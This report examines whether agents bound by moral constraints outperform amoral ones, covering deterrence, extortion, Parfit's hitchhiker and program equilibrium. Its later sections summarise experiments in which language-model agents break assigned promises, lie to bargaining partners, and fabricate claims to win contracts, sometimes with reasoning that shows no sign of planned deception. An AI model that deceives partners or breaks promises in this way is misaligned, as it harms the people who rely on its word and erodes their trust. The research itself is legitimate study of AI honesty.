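McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, opposes nuclear deterrence but rejects the argument that it is wrong simply because it involves an intention to do wrong. He compares two countries facing the same enemy. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders think such an intention would be wrong, so they have deliberately not decided whether they would. Their enemy senses this and is more likely to attack them, and under attack they might launch their weapons after all. Suppose Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and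 would then retaliate nine times in ten, while Incertia has a 10% chance and would retaliate three times in ten. The chance of a retaliatory massacre is then 0.9% for Sinceria and 3% for Incertia, even though only Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate.

McMahan's other example is a head of state who alone controls the weapons, is certain that he will never use them, and can hide this from everyone. His officers intend to obey an order to fire, so his policy is wrong according to the argument from intentions, even though it protects millions of people and carries no risk of a launch. McMahan concludes that deterrence is wrong because of the risk of committing the wrongful act. On this view, the size of the risk matters, and so does what would happen if the country gave up its deterrent.

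He still thinks the objection to actual deterrence is strong, because a real state can't bluff at every level. It needs officers who would fire if ordered, and an attempt to do without them would soon become known. An artificial agent with many copies or subordinates might have the same problem if an enemy could inspect some of them.

### Refusing to pay

Extortion reverses the agent's position, because she now gains if others know what she will never do. Suppose an extortioner demands 20 and threatens harm of 50. An agent who always pays loses 20 each time, while one who always refuses loses 50 only when someone threatens her despite her rule and carries out the threat.

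If extortioners would threaten a payer in ten periods and demand 20 each time, she loses 200. A refuser who suffers the harm of 50 in three of those periods loses 150, and one who suffers it in five loses 250. Refusing is better if she suffers the harm in fewer than four of the ten periods. This threshold of 40% is the demand divided by the harm. It rises to 90% if the extortioner demands 45 and falls to 10% if he demands 5, so a clever extortioner has reason to ask for little.

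Once the threat has arrived, the agent may do better to pay. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the extortioner will carry it out, refusing has an expected loss of 35, while paying costs 20. Her rule has failed to keep him away, just as a deterrent threat has failed by the time someone must carry it out. An agent who refused only because refusal usually discourages extortioners would be tempted to make an exception, and the extortioner may count on this. An agent who believes the demanded act is wrong has a reason to refuse whether or not the rule has worked, so a moral constraint can make her refusal credible when a self-interested resolution would not.

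The rule can fail in several ways. Some threateners will not have heard of it. If 30% of them haven't, and they threaten her and carry out their threats as they would against anyone else, the harm occurs in 30% of the periods. If 15% of the rest do the same because they doubt she will follow the rule, the harm occurs in just over 40% of the periods, and she would have done slightly better to pay every time.

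Others may want to do the harm anyway, so they aren't extortioners in the strict sense, though some might have accepted payment to leave her alone. A threatener may also have bound himself, for example by publicly vowing to punish anyone who refuses. If he made the vow before he learned of her rule, their commitments clash, like those of two bargainers who both insist on 60, and she suffers the harm. He may also punish her to warn his other victims.

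### Do kidnappers respond to refusals?

Government policies on hostages provide some evidence about how often such rules fail. In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) studied terrorist kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. They divided countries into three groups by how often each country made concessions, and used a statistical model that detects sudden changes in the rate of kidnapping. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. Their estimate for the whole period was 26% to 57%.

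Even with the larger figures, refusing may not be worthwhile. If refusal undid the entire increase, kidnappings would fall to between 53% and 61% of the level a payer faces. With a demand of 20 and a harm of 50, refusal would then be better only if kidnappers carried out fewer than about two thirds to three quarters of their threats. The case for refusing is stronger if ransoms fund further attacks, because paying then does more harm than the loss of 20.

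Jenkins (2018), in the RAND paper *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, found little evidence that the no-concessions policy has deterred kidnappings of Americans. He drew on earlier research and on the history of hostage-taking since the United States adopted the policy in the early 1970s.

These conclusions are compatible, because payments might encourage kidnapping in general even if one government's refusal does little to protect its own citizens. A kidnapper may seize whichever foreigner is within reach and learn her nationality later. He may want publicity, or hope that her family or employer will pay even if her government won't. Her government's rule then helps to reduce the total paid to kidnappers, which benefits travellers of every nationality, but she is harmed when it refuses to pay for her. Neither kind of evidence is experimental, and countries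 that pay may also differ from countries that refuse in where their citizens travel and who wants to kidnap them.

### Surrogate goals

An agent might try to make the threatened harm matter less instead of refusing to yield. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that someone gives an agent so that threats target something harmless. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves the local market. The owner could make his AI agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival could then threaten to burn the money and be just as likely to get his way, but if the agent refused and he burned it, the owner would lose nothing.

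Suppose each threatener demands 20 and threatens a harm of 50, and the agent gives in to 60% of threats while the threateners carry out the rest. The owner loses an average of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50, or 32, per threat. If every threatener switches to the harmless substitute, he loses only the 0.6 × 20, or 12. Never yielding would do better than this only if the harm then occurred in fewer than 24% of the cases where extortioners would otherwise have made threats.

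Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with a real threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The agent can only give in or refuse, and should give in to both threats equally often.

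They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, so that the model would respond to the substitute threat as it had to the real one. The third had three steps. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a substitute threat, then translated it into the corresponding real threat, and finally responded to the translation in a fresh conversation. The fourth used the same three steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

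The fresh conversation matters because a model shown that the threat is harmless would have a good reason to refuse, and a threatener who expected this would go back to threatening real harm. In the three-step method, the deciding model is given only the real threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, its response will be the same as without the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in to the substitute threat and how often it had originally given in to the real one. They scored each method by the squared difference between the two rates, so rates of 50% and 60% would give 0.01. Fine-tuning came closest to the original behaviour, with the three-step method close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. Models trained on their own earlier responses did better than those trained on responses from the more powerful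 GPT-4.

They also tested whether the methods changed the models' choices about burning money in general, using 1,216 further scenarios in which money was at risk but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points at most, compared with a little over 5 for the simple prompt and about 9 for fine-tuning. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, the simple prompt changed its choices by more than 10 points. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some standard tests, mainly because the model more often refused to answer. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on test scores.

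The experiments used older models, and Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. That model refused to translate threats so often that the three-step method produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the two rates match trivially. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the prompts to correct both tendencies, so the results come from models that had been adjusted to suit the test.

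Real threats may also lack an obvious harmless counterpart. If the owner could answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of his own, it is unclear how the agent should respond to burning money. More importantly, the experiments included no threatener, so they show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not whether a rival would believe this and choose the harmless threat.

Even a rival who believed in the surrogate goal would have no reason to threaten it instead of the real one, because both threats would work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats. But a rival who didn't know about the surrogate goal would go on making real threats, and the agent would refuse some that it would otherwise have given in to.

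A harmless substitute might also attract more threats. Someone whose conscience would stop him from spreading lies about a restaurant might be willing to threaten to burn his own money. The owner loses 12 to each substitute threat instead of 32 to each real one, so the owner still benefits unless there are more than about 2.7 times as many threats as before.

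## Whether an unconstrained agent can bind itself or pretend

Owners give AI agents surrogate goals to save money, not out of conscience, and they could make the agents keep promises or refuse extortion for the same reason. This suggests an objection to the whole commitment argument. The honest dealer profits because collectors know she can't betray them, so an amoral dealer who could bind himself would profit just as much. He could also choose when to bind himself, while she has to be honest in every case. He would do it before dealing with collectors who will trust him for it, but not in the standing prisoner's dilemma, where a known inability to betray lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0.

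To commit credibly, an unconstrained agent must either keep a commitment when it no longer serves him or find something outside himself that will hold him to it. If he can do neither, he can pretend to be bound.

### The hitchhiker and the toxin

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a man whose car has broken down in the desert. A stranger stops, and the man promises him a large reward, payable when they reach home. But the man never does what would be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying would only cost him money, so he knows he won't pay. The stranger can tell, and drives off without him. Decision theorists now call this case Parfit's hitchhiker.

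A man who would pay his rescuer does better than one who wouldn't, even if strangers can tell the two apart only slightly better than chance. Suppose the rescue is worth 100 to him and the reward is 10. The stranger judges correctly with probability *a* whether someone will pay, and rescues only those he expects to pay. The expected gain is 90*a* for a man who would pay and 100(1 − *a*) for one who wouldn't, so the payer does better if *a* is above about 0.53. In the trust game, by the same calculation, an honest dealer does better than a cheat only if collectors judge correctly more than two thirds of the time, because a successful betrayal is worth much more relative to an honest deal than it is in the rescue.

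In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the other party has no stake in whether the agent follows through. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner detects the intention, and the money arrives in the morning. The person can keep it without drinking, but the rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis or side bets. By the afternoon, drinking can only make the person ill, and anyone who foresees this will struggle to intend it the night before. Kavka concluded that people can't form intentions at will, because an intention needs a reason for the act, and the million dollars is only a reason for intending.

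Gauthier thinks it can be rational to pay the stranger and to drink the toxin. Both acts pass the test he adopted in 1994, that carrying out the commitment must leave the agent better off than if she had never made it. The man is better off at home, even 10 poorer, than left in the desert, and a million dollars is worth a day's illness.

### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

Parfit disagreed. He thought it could be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, but that the act itself would still be irrational. In one of his examples, two people share an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The other can escape by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. But one day the first man forgets about this change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.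 The second man's new disposition makes him ignore the threat, and both die. He could have survived by reconsidering and giving up the coconut, but if he had been known to reconsider, he would still be a slave.

A simpler case also counts against the view that it is rational to act on every disposition that was worth acquiring. Suppose an eccentric pays a man ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose him, for four hours, to tear out a handful of his hair whenever he hears a certain word. Pressing it is clearly rational. But the payment never depended on what he would do later, so if he hears the word at home and can resist, he has no reason to tear out his hair. It would be even stranger to say that, if he had foolishly turned the offer down, he should tear out his hair because the disposition *would have been* worth acquiring.

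MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks what a constrained maximizer's disposition consists of. It might be a permanent mechanism, such as a strong habit or compulsion, that makes her keep a deal whatever she wants at the time. Or it might be a new preference for keeping faith with people who share that preference. With the standing payoffs, this preference would have to be worth more than 2 to her, like the guilt in Frank's theory.

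The mechanism gives partners a guarantee, but MacIntosh argues that it does not make the agent's cooperation rational or voluntary. If she moves second, then by the same reasoning that led her to acquire the mechanism, she should drop it once her partner has cooperated, much as Vorobej argued about retaliation. She wanted the disposition to be permanent because nobody would trust a temporary one, but this only shows that she has "rationally causally configured" herself "to behave irrationally". With the new preference, by contrast, she cooperates willingly and rationally because she now most wants to cooperate. But then she is maximizing without constraint. MacIntosh thinks this second account fits Gauthier's theory better.

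McClennen (1988) reaches a similar position in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. His resolute agent never acts against the preferences she has when she chooses, but those preferences depend on the plan she is following as well as the outcomes. Her disposition benefits her through the opportunities to choose that she gets when others include her in their arrangements, not through the choices themselves.

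Sobel denies that being useful to have makes a preference rational. He imagines someone who is sure that only people who don't want wealth get it. She might have good reason to get rid of her desire for wealth, but the desire could still be rational if it would survive full reflection on what wealth is and what it makes possible.

An agent's success depends more on what it will do, and whether others can predict it, than on how we define "rational." All these accounts agree that an agent known to reconsider at the last moment will be left in the desert. So an amoral agent can get the benefits of commitment only by giving up its freedom to reconsider, which makes it as constrained as the moral agent during the deal.

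### From maximizing to Pareto-optimality

Gauthier eventually stopped treating cooperation as a constraint on maximizing. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Mutual betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma is not Pareto-optimal, because both players prefer mutual cooperation. In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), published 27 years after *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argues that rational agents aim together at Pareto-optimal outcomes if they can expect each other to do so. He makes the same case in *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013) by comparing games in which maximizers reach a Pareto-optimal result unaided with similar games in which they don't. In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected essays, Hurley describes this as a break with the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing".

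Pareto-optimality alone doesn't require a player to cooperate, though. The outcome where one player gets 5 and the other 0 is also Pareto-optimal, since any change would hurt the one with 5. Gauthier therefore adds a fairness rule. He measures each party's gain as a proportion of the most that party could gain, and chooses the outcome that makes the smallest proportion as large as possible. In the standing dilemma, a player can get at most about 4.3 without leaving the other worse off than under mutual betrayal, by betraying in two deals out of three while the partner always cooperates. Mutual cooperation gives each player 60% of the possible gain over mutual betrayal, and no other arrangement gives both players more.

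The hitchhiker case is harder for the new theory. Once the hitchhiker is home, he is better off keeping the money and the stranger is better off if he pays, so both outcomes are Pareto-optimal. Gauthier can rule out keeping the money only by judging the whole plan from before the rescue. This leaves Parfit's question of why a man already at home should be guided by how things looked in the desert.

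Gauthier also wants people to follow rules they *would* have agreed to in an ideal bargain that never took place. In "Twenty-Five On", he says this brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. An egoist might reply that he never wanted a voluntary association. The commitment argument doesn't need the ideal bargain, because a collector deciding whether to send her stamps only cares whether the dealer will keep the deal he actually made.

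### Choosing policies instead of acts

Some decision theorists give the hitchhiker a more direct reason to pay. In *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting the effects of other people's predictions of that output. In *updateless decision theory*, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Under both theories, the hitchhiker should pay, and an agent should drink the toxin if the scanner accurately predicts who will drink. Neither theory gives the man with the button a reason to tear out his hair, because his payment did not depend on a prediction that he would.

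These theories need a starting point from which to compare policies. A puzzle supplies one by stating the probabilities, but a real agent already knows a lot about its own position by the time it compares policies, and it is unclear how much of that knowledge it should set aside. The man threatened over a coconut knows that his policy has already failed, and if he sets that knowledge aside because such accidents were unlikely, he refuses and dies.

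An amoral agent that chose policies well would come close to what the self-binding objection requires. It would keep its word without outside enforcement, but only with people who can predict it well enough. In the trust game, its best policy is to cheat collectors who judge dealers correctly less than two thirds of the time. It would pay a shrewd stranger but cheat a child, whereas a dealer under a side constraint would be honest with both.

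### What it costs to bind oneself case by case

Suppose the honest dealer's constraint gains her 2 in each of 40 dealings a year and costs her 1 in each of 60 others, a net gain of 20. An amoral dealer binds himself only in the 40 dealings where it is worthwhile, paying 0.5 each time for lawyers, deposits or guarantees. If he always manages it, he gains 40 × 1.5, or 60, which is three times as much as she does. He still does better than her if he manages it in more than a third of the 40. But he has to see each opportunity coming and have the means to bind himself at hand. A man already stranded in the desert, for example, has no such means, so he loses the opportunity.

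Also, a collector who sees him post a bond for this deal can infer that he isn't bound in others, so she will want a bond every time. Which dealer does better therefore depends heavily on how cheaply and quickly binding commitments can be made, and computers could make them much cheaper.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz describes players who each submit a program to choose for them. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. One such program for the prisoner's dilemma works as follows:

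1. Compare the other program's text with this program's own text.
2. If the two are identical, keep the deal.
3. Otherwise, betray.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one of them secretly submits a different program in the hope of getting 5, the texts no longer match, so the other program betrays and he gets at most 1. Neither player can therefore gain by changing programs alone. They cooperate in a single round without moral constraints or outside enforcement, which is good evidence for the self-binding objection.

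Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. In this report's prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1, the payoff from mutual betrayal. For example, the first player could always cooperate while the second betrays half the time, giving them average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. The first player would rather accept 1.5 than get 1, but each player has reason to insist on the program it prefers. If they insist on different programs, both get 1, like bargainers whose commitments conflict.

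The program above is also brittle, because a single extra space in one copy makes it betray. A more robust approach is to simulate the other program and respond to what it does. If both programs always did this, they would never finish, because each would be simulating the other simulating it. A program that Oesterheld described in 2019 avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, some simulation eventually cooperates outright, after 20 runs on average. Every simulation above it copies that choice, so both programs cooperate.

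An opponent that always betrays this program gets 1.2 on average, because the program still cooperates with it one time in 20. An opponent that betrays half the time gets about 2.3. Either would get 3 by always cooperating. The program responds the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, however they are written.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the method to larger groups and many more outcomes. Simulation can support all the outcomes that Tennenholtz found if the programs can all see the same random numbers, but not all of them otherwise.

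In all these models, the other side reads the program that actually plays. A real opponent could show one program and run another, so judging its character becomes a matter of checking which software it is running. That may be easier between two companies that let an auditor inspect their servers than between strangers on the internet.

### Contracts between AI agents

Where agents can't read each other's code, a third party can enforce their agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Two players cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player who reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over; otherwise, the player scores nothing.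 The players can promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but they are free to break these promises.

Without contracts, the models failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised. The rates for individual models varied enormously:

| Model | Promised payments not made | Joint score, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 |
| LLaMA Maverick | 13% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 |
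| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% | 0.84 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 |

The more reliable models tended to score higher. This is weak evidence because there were only six models, and poor planning may cause a model both to break promises and to get lost. Some of the missed payments also came from players who had run out of chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model turned the agreed terms into code that made the promised payments automatically. The average joint score rose from 0.77 to 0.89. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games with contracts and 61% without. So automatic enforcement can partly make up for agents' unreliability.

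Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contracts. A judge model reread the negotiation each turn and decided whether the agreement covered a proposed move, and both players finished in only 46% of games. Players promised each other about as much help in these contracts as in the coded ones, an average of 2.6 squares per game. But they needed four chips from each other in total, so they still had to make further deals. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many. In 94% of refusals, they cited the contract as a reason for not needing the deal.

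This exposes a weakness of contracts, which cover only what the parties thought to include. Someone who is trustworthy in general remains so in situations the contract doesn't cover. The experiment otherwise favored contracts, since enforcement was free and certain. It also used small boards and single encounters, mostly with one game per board for each model.

On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. An amoral agent in a strong position might see little reason to sign, although Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed chances to demand more.

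### When observation is slightly unreliable

An agent without such machinery depends on others noticing that it has bound itself. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that even a very small chance of misreading a commitment can destroy its value.

Suppose a dealer decides whether to bind himself to honesty, and the collector then gets a report of his decision that is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain that he has bound himself, she will assume an unfavourable report is a mistake and send her stamps anyway. But then he would do better to stay unbound and get 5 instead of 3. She can foresee this, so she can't be certain that he has bound himself. If neither randomizes, the only equilibrium is for him to stay unbound and for her to ignore the report and refuse to deal. Both then get 1, the same as if she couldn't observe his decision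 at all.

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that these games also have an equilibrium in which the players randomize, and that its outcome approaches the one with perfect observation as errors become rarer. In this example, the dealer binds himself 98% of the time. The collector always sends her stamps after a favourable report, and about half the time after an unfavourable one. He averages 2.99 and she averages 2.94. Van Damme and Hurkens also offer a theory of how players choose between equilibria, and it selects this one.

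Bagwell's argument works because the collector can deduce the dealer's decision from his incentives, so she learns nothing new from the report. She can't deduce from incentives whether a dealer's upbringing gave him a conscience, or whether a company trained a rule into its AI system. If she knows only that some dealers are constrained and others aren't, she has to rely on what she observes. If reports are wrong 1% of the time, it makes sense for her to follow them whenever the share of constrained dealers is between about 0.5% and 98%. If they are wrong 20% of the time, the range is 11% to 67%. A constraint that nobody chose for gain can therefore be easier to believe in than one adopted for strategic reasons.

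### Faking the signs of honesty

If collectors respond to signs of honesty, a cheat has more reason to display them than an honest dealer does, because he gains 4 from being trusted and the honest dealer gains only 2. Suppose dealers can pay 3 to join a guild whose members all claim to be honest. Honest dealers would lose money by joining, while cheats would still profit. A sign can separate the two only if it costs a cheat more than 4 and an honest dealer less than 2. A printed code of ethics would not meet this condition, though the involuntary blushing that Frank describes might.

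A long record of honest deals is harder to fake, because even a cheat has to deal honestly to build one. Suppose he has *m* more deals to come after this one. Betraying now gains him 2, but if word gets out he loses 2 in each later deal. Betrayal is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is less than 1/*m*, which is 2% with 50 deals to come. A careful pretender will behave honestly nearly all the time. If a careless one betrays because he thinks the chance is 1% when it is 10%, he gains 2 but loses an average of 10, so he does worse than an honest dealer. Even a careful pretender will cheat in his last deal, though, because he has no later deals to lose.

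Gauthier thinks no one can get certain benefits by pretending. As Hurley explains, Gauthier's later essays compare morality with friendship. Someone who acts only for his own benefit can't be a true friend, so he misses whatever good a life of friendship offers. But an agent whose goal is to collect stamps may get just as many by convincingly imitating friendship.

### Language models and public promises

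Some AI systems don't even act consistently as if their announcements bind them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six games, played in groups of three to five. The prompt told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, then asked what it would really do in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with individual rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

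Many of these broken promises hurt nobody. In one game, going to a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half the group go. If all three members of a group say they will stay at home, one can change her mind and have a good evening without making the others worse off. Breaking a promise does hurt the others in another game, where each player can put up to five tokens into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. If three players promise all their tokens and keep their word, each ends up with 7.5. If one of them secretly contributes nothing, she ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

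Shi and colleagues calculated how often the models broke a promise in each way when the game gave them an opportunity:

| Effect of breaking the promise | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|
| Model gains, group does not lose | 72.9% |
| Model gains, group loses | 38.4% |
| Model does not gain, group gains | 27.7% |
| Model does not gain, group does not gain | 19.3% |

The second row shows the case closest to betrayal. The models were about half as likely to break a promise when the group lost by it as when the group didn't, which shows some restraint but far less than a side constraint would require. GPT-5.1 also rated the models' written reasoning in 20,428 cases of broken promises. Most models seldom acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise, so a partner who checked it for signs of planned deception would often find none.

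The study provides less evidence about promises that models make themselves. The experimenters assigned every possible combination of announcements, so a model might be told that it had promised something it would never have offered. Shi and colleagues think that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own as well. It is also plausible that such models would keep their own promises, since a person might feel free to ignore a promise that someone else had made in her name. The prompts also told the models to maximize their payoffs, and the games ended after one round.

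Qwen3-30B broke the fewest promises in these games, but in the board game of Wyse and colleagues it failed to make 94% of the payments it had promised. A partner who had tested it only in these games would have badly misjudged how it would behave in the board game.

### Looking for excuses

An agent with a sincere constraint may also escape it by controlling what it knows. *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (Rabin, 1995) compares someone who wants to avoid harming others with someone who pursues her own interest under a rule against causing harm. The two may act identically if they have the same fixed beliefs, but they differ when they can choose what to find out.

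Suppose two stamp dealers each sell a stamp only if the chance that it is forged is at most 40%. One cares about his customers, and the other only follows the rule. Both can have an expert check a stamp for free. If a stamp has a 30% chance of being forged, the caring dealer asks the expert and sells it only if it is genuine. The rule-follower is already allowed to sell it, so he doesn't ask, and 30% of the customers who buy such stamps from him get a forgery.

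If the chance of forgery is 70%, the rule-follower needs some evidence that the stamp is genuine, but wants only enough to let him sell it. He would like a lenient expert who passes every genuine stamp and about two in seven of the forgeries. The expert then passes half the stamps, and exactly 40% of those are forged. He sells them all with a clear conscience. Rabin proves that, whatever information costs, the rule-follower causes at least as much harm as the person who cares, and sometimes more.

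In the short run, this helps the rule-follower. He gets some of the profits of cheating without having to lie, and because he believes he is keeping his rule, he shows none of the guilt that might give him away. But his customers eventually find the forgeries and may conclude that his rule is worth little. A rule that depends on a judgement, such as "never sell a stamp that is probably forged", gives him much more room for this than "never send an empty envelope". If he also holds himself responsible for how he gathers evidence, he loses that room and, Rabin finds, behaves much like the dealer who cares.

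Rabin also warns against relying on laboratory experiments, which usually make the moral choice obvious. Outside the laboratory, people can more easily interpret their obligations in their own favour, so players who return money in a trust game may be less trustworthy in business.

### Who wants to be bound?

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, let 9,323 people restrict or enlarge this kind of room. Each advised a client on which of two products to choose. Product A paid $1.20 on average, and product B paid either $1.60 or $0.80, with equal probability. The adviser saw the result of one random draw from product B, which was some evidence of its quality. She also learned which product would earn her a 15-cent commission if she recommended it. If the draw was bad and the commission was for B, recommending B cost the client an average of 20 cents.

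Every adviser saw both the draw and the commission, but could choose which to see first. Seeing the draw first commits her to judging the products before she knows which one she would like to be better, while learning the commission first makes it easier to discount an inconvenient draw. In a separate experiment where advisers could not choose the order, those with a conflict of interest gave more honest advice if they saw the draw first.

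When the choice was free, 45% of a general sample and 55% of a sample of finance and legal professionals chose to see the draw first. When advisers had to pay for their preferred order, 30% paid to see the draw first and 41% paid to see the commission first. People who chose the draw first also tended to behave more morally in a separate task, and were more willing to avoid learning about the commission altogether.

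Saccardo and Serra-Garcia gave advisers their preferred order only 75% of the time, so they could separate the effect of the order from the character of the people who chose it. Among advisers who got their preferred order and faced a conflict of interest, those who had wanted to see the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who had wanted to see the draw first. Among advisers who didn't get their preferred order, there was no gap. Advisers who wanted to be honest therefore still needed the commitment of seeing the draw first, just as those who wanted an excuse needed to see the commission first. Lai, Wang and Yang (2026) have registered a laboratory replication over several rounds, *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, which should show whether advisers change their behaviour with experience.

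These results count somewhat against the idea that an amoral agent binds itself whenever this is useful, because the people who chose to be bound were generally more moral. But the commission depended only on the recommendation, so a selfish adviser had nothing to gain by binding herself. A fairer test would let clients see which order an adviser had chosen before deciding whether to hire her. Some evidence suggests that clients would use this information. In a further experiment, other participants chose the order for the advisers, and they were more likely to show the draw first if their own pay depended on how well the client did.

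## How constrained agents fare against unconstrained opponents

In several recent experiments, AI agents competed or bargained for money or points while researchers recorded which agents lied, colluded or broke agreements. Few of these experiments imposed a constraint on any agent. Most compared models that happened to differ in honesty, which makes it hard to separate the effects of honesty and skill.

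### Haggling over rice and soap

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and canned tuna. The seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer had a higher maximum, so any price in between benefited both. In each of up to six rounds, both sides simultaneously sent a message and a price. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint between the two. If it never did, both got nothing. In some conditions, one side knew both limits and the other knew only the range that its partner's limit came from. Each of five models played against a copy of itself 80 times per condition.

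The informed side took between 28% and 42% of the surplus (the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits), although bargaining theory predicts it will take most of it and it regularly misled its partner. A judge model rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful, with 2 for withholding information without lying. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. One seller that could have accepted $1.29 for its goods claimed that $1.95 was a fair price, barely above its costs.

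This does not show that honesty helps an agent bargain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured the agents' honesty rather than assigning it, and all the informed agents scored low, so there was no honest group to compare them with. The informed agents seem to have done badly because they conceded too much to the ambitious prices their uninformed partners named. An honest agent that conceded as readily would have done no better. Each model also played against itself, so it lost in one role whatever it gained in the other, and all five averaged about half the surplus regardless of how honest they were.

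The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. When the trained agent knew both limits, training moved the price in its favour by 35% to 47% of the surplus. Its honesty score also fell, by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. One trained seller's average price was higher than the goods were worth to the buyer, who would have done better to walk away.

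Training for profit evidently makes a model less honest, but it is less clear that the dishonesty earned the profit, because training also changed the prices the agents named. In one comparison, a model trained in both roles sent almost the same bland messages as the untrained model but named more aggressive prices. An agent that named those prices without lying might have earned nearly as much. When two copies of the trained model met, they also closed fewer deals. In one condition, the seller gained 15% of the surplus compared with an untrained pair, while the buyer lost 22%.

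No agent remembered earlier negotiations, so a liar never met a partner who knew its record.

### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a client's contract. Each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines, but the client sees only what the agents claim. GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor that compares the claims with the profiles. The 50 contracts cover fields ranging from technology consulting to retail.

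After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened, including its competitor's moves, drew a lesson and rewrote its own written instructions. It did this only once, and the underlying models stayed the same. The table shows how often each model won before and after the rewrite.

| Model | Deception allowed: before | After | Deception not mentioned: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 12% | 56% | 8% | 44% |
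| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 24% | 4% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 30% | 2% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 46% | 6% | 48% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 42% | 10% | 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 6% | 46% | 4% | 36% |

Before the revision, permission to deceive made almost no difference, partly because the agents deceived the client without it. When the prompt did not mention deception, 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood. Permission mainly led the agents to lie more frequently, and Ying and colleagues think the agents mistook fabricating more for being more persuasive.

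After the revision, the agents won far more often, and a larger share of what they said was deceptive. But studying a lost bid may also have helped them write pitches that were clearer or better suited to GPT-4o, and the win rates do not separate this effect from that of deception.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to look for honest ways to win. With this guidance, Gemini won every contract, but the auditor still counted more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised their instructions without guidance. The guided agents deceived in fewer of their turns, but they were not under anything like a side constraint.

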